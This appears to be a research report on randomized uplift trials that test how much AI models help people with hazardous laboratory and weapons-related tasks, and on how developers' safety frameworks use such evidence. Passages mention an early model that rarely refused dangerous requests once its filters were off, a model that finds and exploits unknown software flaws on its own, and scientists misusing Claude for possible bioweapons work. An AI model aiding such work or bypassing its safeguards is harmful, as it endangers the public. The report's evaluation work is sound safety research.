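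Some standard ethical advice doesn't suit trials on hazardous topics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study, so that they don't miss out. That is fair for a writing assistant, but researchers testing a model without safeguards should not give more people access to it afterward. They could offer the control group the ordinary public version or extra pay instead.

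Hong and colleagues also consulted a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks of publication and authorised it. Two funders each had a seat, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include developers of the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and reported that the funders had no authority over the design or running of the study. But outsiders can't know whether the board would have approved publishing an alarming result as readily, a doubt that a board without funders would avoid.

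### What to publish and what to withhold

One practitioner complained that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Researchers can usually publish such details, along with sample sizes and success rates, without helping an attacker. Scoring guides, detailed protocols and conversations with the model are more sensitive.

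*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish their full protocol, data, instructions, scoring guides and prompts. It ranks openness in levels that build on each other, starting with disclosing what was done, then sharing the materials, then having an independent party verify them. A trial that withholds its scoring guide could therefore fall short at the sharing level even if a government institute had checked everything.

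*STREAM (ChemBio)* handles secrecy better by letting a developer leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Many developers could do this without much extra work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three developers' reports with the STREAM criteria, notes that several companies already share many details with outside organisations.

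Researchers often preregister a study, which means recording the planned methods and main outcome before collecting data, so that they can't choose the most flattering result later. Since a public plan for a hazardous task could expose sensitive methods, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national institutes keep secure registries and review the plans before the trial starts.

Researchers can have good reasons to change a registered plan. After the Active Site trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original because of limits on the materials they had supplied. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have picked the threshold to favour one side. But a lower threshold can still affect the measured uplift, because more people meet it. The 33 guidelines recommend that researchers who change how they measure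 success report the results under both measures.

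## What do a trial's results rule out?

A small trial that finds no significant difference is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Readers can learn more from it by looking at which effects the data make implausible.

In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The trial could still have missed a large benefit from AI.

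### Planning for an easier set of tasks

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by simulating its results. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Under those assumptions, about 75 people in each group would give the trial 90% power. The table compares their assumptions with the trial's actual results.

| Task | Control group: assumed | Control group: actual | AI group: assumed | AI group: actual |
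|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Cloning and virus production were far harder than pilot testing and expert advice had suggested. The planners also expected AI to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points for cloning and only 5 for cell culture, but nearly the reverse happened.

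Other people were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result before it was known. Their median forecasts were 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group.

With so few successes, only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. The control group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13, about 2.6 times the control group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). A new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

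The trial still rules out the gain of 21.6 percentage points that its planners hoped to detect, because the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. The 40% success rate they assumed for the AI group is also not credible for these people, tasks and models, because the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 13%.

But the trial doesn't rule out the assumed risk ratio. The assumed rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is a ratio of about 2.1, and the interval around the observed ratio extends to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not enable a large share of these beginners to finish, but weak evidence about whether AI doubled a small chance of finishing.

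### Combining the five tasks

Because the separate results were so imprecise, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model. The model treats AI's effects on the tasks as related but not identical, and pulls the estimate for each task towards the average, which statisticians call borrowing strength. The estimate for a task with few successes moves further than the estimate for one with many, because its data are less informative.

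The model also allows for some participants being better at laboratory work in general, as some clearly were. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, we would expect fewer than two people in the control group to have managed both, but at least five did.

| What the model estimates | Risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
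| All three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A new, "typical" task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The first estimate is above 1 even though the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, with an observed risk ratio of 0.79. Nine successes provide little information, and the AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, so the model raised the estimate. That is reasonable if AI affects the tasks in similar ways. If it helps with some and misleads people on others, as it may have done with cloning, combining the tasks could hide the difference.

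The upper limit of 2.62 means that, given the model and its prior, there is a 2.5% probability that the true ratio for a typical task is higher. (The interval around the observed main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) This limit is strong evidence against a claim that mid-2025 models made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task like these. The estimate is consistent with a doubling or with no benefit.

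The limit also applies only to a single task about as difficult as the five in the trial. A harder task could have a larger risk ratio even if AI were no more helpful. For example, tripling the odds of success gives a ratio of 1.5 when the starting rate is 50% and 2.9 when it is 1%. In the trial, 78% of the control group passed the pipetting task, so its risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.3.

Gains can also multiply over a long procedure. A ratio of 1.42 on each of three independent steps gives a ratio of 2.9 for completing all three. The model's estimate for the core tasks doesn't show this multiplication, probably in part because the same people tended to pass several tasks.

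Hong and colleagues did not plan this analysis before the trial. They tried four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave similar overall estimates, so the choice made little difference. A more serious limitation is that five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks. The interval for a new task therefore depends partly on what the researchers assumed about that variation.

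### Should uplift studies test hypotheses?

After their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also think regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes people make at each stage, which could show where a safeguard would help.

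Later analysis of the Active Site trial gives them some support. The main outcome showed little about why people failed, but Rodriguez and colleagues learned a good deal by reading the conversations and notebooks.

The argument about differences between people is weaker, because random assignment is designed to deal with them. Variation means a trial needs more participants, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

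The Active Site trial's mixed results also show why registration is useful. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and faster at cell culture, but slightly behind on the main outcome. Researchers could have led with the steps to argue that AI was dangerous, or left them out to argue that it was safe. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants started and the detailed analysis plan before learning who had used AI. Readers can therefore tell which results tested a prediction and which came from exploring the data.

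It seems best to keep registration but pay less attention to whether a result is statistically significant. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers should estimate the size of an effect, not only test its direction. For the main result, the wide interval around the risk ratio is much more informative than the P value of 0.759, which came from a one-sided test for a benefit.

### How many people does a rare success require?

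Romero-Severson and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group. They divide one by the probability that the imagined attacker would give up after a failed attempt. A very determined attacker might have a 1% chance of giving up, which gives a group of 100. They reason that, in this case, researchers would want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

The rule mixes up two probabilities. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would make 100 attempts on average if none succeeded. That is a reason to let each participant try many times, but it doesn't determine how many participants to recruit.

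A trial of 100 people is too small to reliably detect a 1% success rate. If each person has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so more than a third of such trials would have no successes. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 people. If none of 100 people succeeds, the result rules out only success rates above about 3%.

A single success would not show that AI caused it, either. If nobody in an equally large control group succeeded, the AI group would need five successes for a significant result, even on a test that looks only for a benefit. If the AI group's success rate were 1%, a trial would need about 670 people in each group for an 80% chance of at least five successes in the AI group. Romero-Severson and colleagues present their rule only as a starting point and say larger studies are better, but 100 people would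 often be too few even for a purely descriptive study.

### Why a trial may understate or overstate the risk

Even a very precise result would describe what happened under the trial's conditions, which differ from those a malicious person would face. Some of these differences affect how many people succeed, and some affect the gap between the groups. The success rate and the gap don't always rise or fall together.

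| Condition in the Active Site trial | Success rates, compared with real misuse | Uplift, compared with real misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners had little practice with AI | Probably too low in the AI group | Probably too low |
| Models dated from mid-2025 | Too low for people with better models | Probably too low |
| Participants had eight weeks | Too low for someone with more time | Unclear |
| The models' safety classifiers were off | Too high for users of protected models | Too high for users of protected models |
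| Researchers supplied the laboratory and materials | Too high | Unclear |
| Participants did the tasks separately | Too high | Unclear |

Weak elicitation is probably the main reason to think the trial understates what AI could add. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, points out that such trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Beginners may take a long time to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a newer AI system specialised for biology, makes fewer errors in analysing data and writing protocols. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

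The effect of the time limit is harder to predict. In the cell culture task, half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45. If AI mainly speeds people up, the control group would eventually catch up, and the measured uplift would be smaller in a longer trial. The uplift would be larger if AI instead gets people past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them for good. The trial lasted eight weeks, which was too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

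The researchers supplied the laboratory, separated the tasks and simplified the cloning task. Active Site also notes that the harmless virus people made is generally considered easier to build than influenza. So a success rate of 5% or 7% overstates how many similar beginners could complete a whole project unaided.

Both groups had the same advantages, so the trial doesn't necessarily overstate uplift. If AI is also good at helping people set up a laboratory or join the steps together, the trial didn't measure that help. If most people would get stuck at those stages with or without AI, help with the later steps would make little practical difference. The METR article concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

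### Using a model now and after years of practice

A trial of new users can't show how well people could use a model after several years of getting better at it, which is often what safety researchers want to know. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse this with how well people can use the same model today.

Suppose a model raises beginners' success rate from 5% to 8% this year, but would raise it to 25% for people who had spent three years learning how to ask it questions, send it photographs and check its answers. A trial that found the 3-point gain would be correct but useless for predicting the model's eventual effect. The longer-term figure matters most for models that anyone can download, because people can keep using them for as long as they like.

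Researchers could estimate how much the same model would help people three years later by recruiting people who are already very good at using AI, or by giving some participants weeks of training instead of four hours. Comparing them with beginners using that model would show how much practice matters. These people would still lack techniques that nobody has discovered yet, so the estimate would probably be too low.

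A trial's results also become outdated as models change. METR counted four frontier models launched while the Active Site trial was running, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave better advice on the cloning task. A second trial in a later year would not isolate the effect of better models, because people would also be more used to AI and the internet would have changed.

Testing an old and a new model at the same time avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

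The pilot had no group without AI, so it measured how much more the newer model helped than the older one, not the total uplift from either. It also covered only one programming task. But a laboratory trial could use the same method by giving one group a 2025 model, another a current model and a third only the internet. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and its co-author says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. The extra group would still need enough participants, or the trial would lose statistical power.

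Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to keep results up to date. Researchers would occasionally run a large laboratory study, find the exact points where AI helped, and turn them into a benchmark of text, video and audio for every new model. The benchmark would show when a model had stopped making a known mistake, but not whether beginners could act on the better advice, and it could miss kinds of help that no earlier model had offered.

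### What a null result says about other routes

Researchers have to narrow a task to study it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. The Active Site trial covered beginners working alone on one kind of laboratory project, and did not cover experts, teams, chemistry or computer attacks.

One null result may only slightly lower the chance that AI helps greatly with at least one route. Suppose there are four routes, and a 20% chance that AI helps greatly with each, independently of the others. The chance that it helps greatly with at least one is 59%. If a perfect trial rules out great help with one route, the chance falls only to 49%. A malicious person could also choose whichever route AI made easiest.

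The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. The METR article notes that models' benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise and fall together, so a poor result in one field is some evidence about the others. The strength of that evidence depends on why AI failed to help. If beginners didn't know how to question a model, they would probably have the same problem in other fields. If the models made mistakes particular to DNA design, the result would be little evidence about chemistry.

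Some of the untested routes will be much harder to study, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no standard procedure to judge an original design against.

### Forecasts made before the result

Parry and colleagues recorded people's expectations before the result was known, so they can show that it wasn't obvious in advance, even if it seems obvious in hindsight. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

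| | Control group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecasts | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median forecasts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents' median forecasts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 people would have had four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time. So even the superforecasters, the most cautious forecasters, overestimated how often people with AI would succeed. The median forecast of 12% for the control group is still plausible, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

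Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, and Parry and colleagues conclude that virologists performed worst. But virologists also expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, and their predicted ratio of 1.3 is very close to the pooled estimate for the core tasks. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than how much AI would help. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be due to chance.

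The control group's result was informative in its own right, because it gives future trials a measured success rate for beginners without AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but the trial's result may not be the only reason, because they had seen one another's forecasts by then.

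The respondents also said how a future trial's results would affect their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, their median estimate would be 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of the control group, it would be 0.7%, and if half succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These numbers are judgements and could be badly wrong, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

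The median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The respondents made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and the forecasts may be too low. A third of the people with AI who completed the cloning task also completed all three core tasks. If better planning advice raised the number who completed cloning from 12 to between 18 and 25, as in the earlier rough calculation, and a third of them still completed all three, the AI group's success rate would already be about 8% to 11%.

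A repeat trial of the same size would probably miss such a change. If the control group's true rate stayed at 6.6% and the AI group's rose to 11%, the trial would have at most about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. A new trial would need many more people, or a main outcome that more participants can reach.

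## What do uplift results mean for decisions about dual-use risk?

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish such a trial. The largest developers make this decision under safety frameworks, company documents that list dangerous abilities and the protections each one requires. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger protections apply. Most thresholds for biology and chemistry refer to a particular kind of user, so a trial can help show whether a model has reached one only if the participants resemble that user.

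### Which users do the thresholds cover?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, for non-novel weapons, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic background.

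The higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model reaches it if such a team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that it revised this threshold in May to better match the danger it had in mind.

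OpenAI divides users in a similar way in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model is in Tier 1 if it gives experts only minor help, and in Tier 2 if it helps novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It is in Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making certain biological threats with no human involved.

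OpenAI also has an older set of rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, with thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. These rules may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

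Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, classifies users by their resources rather than training. A model reaches the critical level if its help to "low to medium resourced actors" in specified scenarios would add expected harm on a severe scale. In April, Google added a lower level for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Threshold | User | Comparison | Trial that could test it |
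|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None specified | STEM students with and without the model, on harmless versions of known procedures |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models of 2023 | Teams with the model against teams with a leading specialist |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | Novices with and without the model, on harmless versions of known procedures |
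| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody | None specified | Experts with and without the model, on a harmless new design; the model working alone |
| Google, critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Teams with fixed budgets, plus an estimate of harm |

Because the comparisons differ, the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Help that was already available from a 2023 chatbot counts towards Google's critical level, but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

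The Active Site trial comes closest to testing the thresholds for novices, since most of its participants were undergraduates. It didn't cover obtaining materials or using a weapon, both of which matter for Anthropic's lower threshold.

Anthropic's higher threshold is much harder to test because it depends on whether a model can replace a specialist. Researchers would have to show that teams with the model were not much worse than teams with a specialist, and failing to find a difference wouldn't show that. If "much worse" means half a standard deviation, and the two kinds of team are equally good, a trial would need about 50 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the model teams are not much worse. That would mean recruiting about 50 of the few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic's crop exercises had five or six teams, and all of them had the model. Decisions about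 this threshold will probably still depend on judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### How developers used the evidence in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

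These decisions need different evidence. A developer can treat a model as dangerous in novices' hands without a trial that proves it. If the developer is wrong, it will have put strong protections on a model that didn't need them and refused some scientists' harmless questions. Deciding that a model is below a threshold is riskier, because a mistake could leave a real danger without adequate protection. For novel weapons, a model that crossed the threshold would commit Anthropic to extending its existing protections to a wider range of uses.

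Anthropic based much of its judgement of an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, on weaknesses that people found while using it, such as its failure to point out problems in over-optimistic plans. A world-leading specialist would point them out, so this is reasonable evidence that the model couldn't replace one. But the result also depends on the people in the exercise. A better-prepared team might avoid much of the problem by asking a second model to criticise every plan.

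OpenAI has an explicit policy of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* gives the example of ChatGPT Agent, which the company classified as having High capability in biology because it might meaningfully help novices.

Under a rule like this, a developer would need a trial precise enough to rule out a worrying benefit to justify weaker protections, so an inconclusive trial wouldn't be enough. Even when Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the Active Site trial, their estimate for a typical task was consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by as much as 2.6. A trial can still justify stronger protections, as one at Amazon did.

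#### Amazon's trial

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, turned the general wording of safety frameworks into criteria a trial could test. They recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group had an unreleased model from the start, a second had only internet search, and a third wrote plans with internet search on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. The 67 experts who scored the plans didn't know which ones involved the model.

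Before the trial, the researchers defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement in at least one score, by 10% or more of its scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further to address the problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers retested the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

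The standard could understate a model's risk, because a model that greatly helped people write a plan from scratch but didn't help them revise one would not meet it, even though an attacker might need only the first kind of help. It could also overstate the risk, because nobody in the trial revised a plan without the model, and some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. The researchers could have measured this by giving the internet-only group a second day too.

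The trial also allows a direct comparison of instruction quality and uplift. In every field, experts rated more than 10% of the model's instructional help as equal to an expert's or better, with shares ranging from 19% to 69%. A developer that looked only at instruction quality would have flagged all four fields, although three showed no material uplift. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the scores depend on experts' predictions of what would have worked.

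#### Tests without users

OpenAI's recent system cards seem to rely more on tests of the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model must predict whether each experiment supported a hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether the model could help researchers choose what to test, but the score doesn't measure whether researchers would choose better with its help. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, from questions about troubleshooting to predictions about proteins. None of their titles refers to a trial with people, though the company may run trials that it doesn't publish.

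For some thresholds, testing the model alone is the right approach. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold's definition doesn't depend on a user's skill, so an uplift trial would be the wrong test. Human trials can still show who could direct such a model, or whether defenders could stop it.

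### Uplift is one part of a risk estimate

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't show how much harm a model might add. That also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how likely they are to succeed without AI, whether they can get materials, and how much damage they would do. A simple estimate is:

added harm = people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm per success

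In this invented example, AI helps novices far more than specialists when the effect is a ratio.

| | Novices | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Chance of success with AI | 10 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Risk ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
| Expected added successes | 0.009 | 0.1 |

The specialists account for about 11 times as many added successes, although there are only ten of them and AI raises their chance of success by half. If each of their successes did five times as much damage, they would account for about 55 times as much added harm.

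Limited access to materials can shrink the gain from AI without changing the ratio between success rates with and without it. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in a trial that supplies everything people need. If only one in 50 people who tried the task in real life could get the materials, and AI didn't help them do so, the gain would be 0.4 points. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for concentrating on biological and chemical threats. Making a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, specialised equipment and material that is very hard to get, so better advice from AI may make little difference.

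AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. Someone who had thought an attack was impossible might try after a chatbot made it look manageable, while someone who feared the developer was monitoring conversations might give up. Uplift trials can't measure either effect because researchers recruit the participants and give them the task.

The people who forecast the Active Site result also treated uplift as only one part of the risk. In their median estimates, a fivefold rise in the AI group's success rate slightly more than doubled the chance of a very large outbreak.

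Google considers several of these factors when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, including how widely it plans to release a model, how often people have misused similar ones, and how well its safeguards work. It also considers what is already available. If another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk.

That reasoning is sound for a single release, but when every developer uses it, it leads to the "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little to what competitors offer while the total risk grows. Google's thresholds avoid this problem by comparing models with a world without generative AI.

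### Should researchers study novices or experts first?

The best argument for starting with novices is their number. Suppose a country has 300 million people, including 200,000 with PhDs in biology, and one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. That would be about 300 people without a biology PhD and 0.2 with one. With the chances of success in the table above, AI would add about 0.0027 successes among the novices and 0.002 among the PhDs. The novices would then be the slightly larger concern, even though each would still be extremely unlikely to succeed.

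This result assumes that trained and untrained people are equally likely to try to cause harm. If PhDs were twice as likely, they would be the larger concern again. Past attacks give some reason to take the risk from trained people seriously. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. But these cases are too few to estimate how common such people are.

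Another argument for starting with experts is that their results may give earlier warning. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they may benefit from a new AI ability long before beginners can. By the time a trial finds a large effect on novices, people with some training may have been using the same help for months or years.

Experts won't always benefit first. Beginners seem to gain more on some easier tasks, and an expert who can already do a task may show no gain. The people most worth studying may be those who have some training but lack one particular piece of knowledge or technique. A trial that recruited only complete beginners or only leading specialists would miss them.

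Cost has so far been a reason to study novices rather than experts. Experts are expensive, hard to recruit and very different from one another, since a researcher three years out of a PhD may have little in common with a professor. A crossover trial would reduce these problems by having each expert do one task with the model and a similar one without it, with half using the model first. It would need only (1 − r)/2 times as many people as an ordinary trial, where r is the correlation between people's scores on the two tasks. If r is 0.6, 20 experts would provide as much information as 100 in an ordinary trial.

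This works only if what people learn on one task doesn't help with the other, and if the tasks are equally hard or the researchers swap them between participants. Those conditions are easier to meet for an afternoon of planning than for weeks of laboratory work.

The choice also depends on which decisions the developer has yet to make. Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as over its threshold for people with basic training, so another trial showing that novices benefit would not change that classification. A good trial with expert teams could change its decision about novel weapons. Trials with novices are more valuable to a developer that still classifies its model as safe for novices to use, or that wants to know whether its protections are stronger than necessary.

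#### What one case of misuse can show

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

The case is evidence that scientists use chatbots for work that worries developers, so misuse by experts is more than a theoretical concern. It also shows that a developer can sometimes notice such use and stop it. But work that could support a weapons programme may have another purpose, which is the basic difficulty with dual-use research.

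One case can't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without it. It also can't show that experts are a greater danger than novices. Anthropic could report only the people it caught, and experts' requests may be easier to recognise as dangerous than novices' vague questions, though experts might also be better at hiding what they were doing. To estimate how common each kind of misuse is, researchers would need to know how often monitoring misses it.

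### Righetti's case for regular trials

In an article for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site trial, argues that benchmarks alone can no longer rule out a risk. Developers could take reassurance from low scores when models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

A careful trial takes many weeks, but a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers received access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November, 22 days after testers received access. By comparison, participants in the Active Site trial worked for eight weeks.

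Short tests can still be useful. SecureBio found that an early version of an OpenAI model, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The testers could find this problem by sending requests to the model, without training beginners or waiting for cells to grow.

Righetti therefore proposes running large trials on a separate schedule, ideally every six months, while developers keep running benchmarks on each new model. One trial could cover several models, and its results would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted. For example, if novices' success rose along with scores on a benchmark, developers would have more reason to rely on that benchmark until the next trial.

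The results would often arrive after the tested model had been replaced. If a model were released just after one trial began, the next trial might not start for six months, and its laboratory work might take another two. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 only about two months apart. The trials would therefore be more useful for checking developers' methods than for approving individual models.

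The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's article for METR. He estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so a trial is not unusually expensive. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now often beat one within months. He thinks the main obstacle to trials is finding people who can run them well. Active Site needed four people working on its trial for more than a year. AI companies could pay for future trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

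A trial that could detect smaller effects would cost more. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. Detecting a doubling of the control group's 6.6% success rate would take roughly 350 people in each group, which would cost about $8.7 million at that rate. The actual cost would probably be lower because some costs, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of participants.

Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent safety classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that waited for an alarming result would have to delay its next release or rely on safeguards that nobody had properly tested.

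Early safeguards can block legitimate scientific questions before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Righetti argues that using them early gives developers time to reduce these mistakes. He also recommends deciding in advance which trial results would make strong safeguards necessary. Amazon's trial shows that a developer can do this, although its criteria were for written plans and would need changing for laboratory work.

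### Models that nobody can recall

This schedule is safe only if a developer can correct a mistake. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards or withdraw it when a later trial gives a worrying result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's rules, similarly argues that the stakes of misuse are relatively low for hosted models, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model.

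Developers can't do this with openly released models. Once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a model), the developer can't get every copy back, and users can remove the safeguards. Righetti accepts that his proposal doesn't work for these releases. He writes that it also fails if the possible harm before the next trial is too great to tolerate. That may be true even of some hosted models, since withdrawing one after a catastrophic attack would be too late.

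Google recognises that releasing weights can let people remove safeguards, but its framework still allows an open release if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits can be considerable, because outside researchers can study an open model and scientists can adapt it to their own work without asking a company for permission. However, the developer has to weigh the benefits against the risks once, with whatever evidence it has on the day of release.

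A safer approach would be to offer the model as a hosted service first, run the trial, and publish the weights only if the result was reassuring. Open models have usually been somewhat behind the best closed ones, so trials of closed models could also give early evidence about what open models will soon be able to do. Both approaches also need tests of modified versions, because someone who downloads a model can train it further on biology, and a trial of the original would not measure how much the altered model could help.
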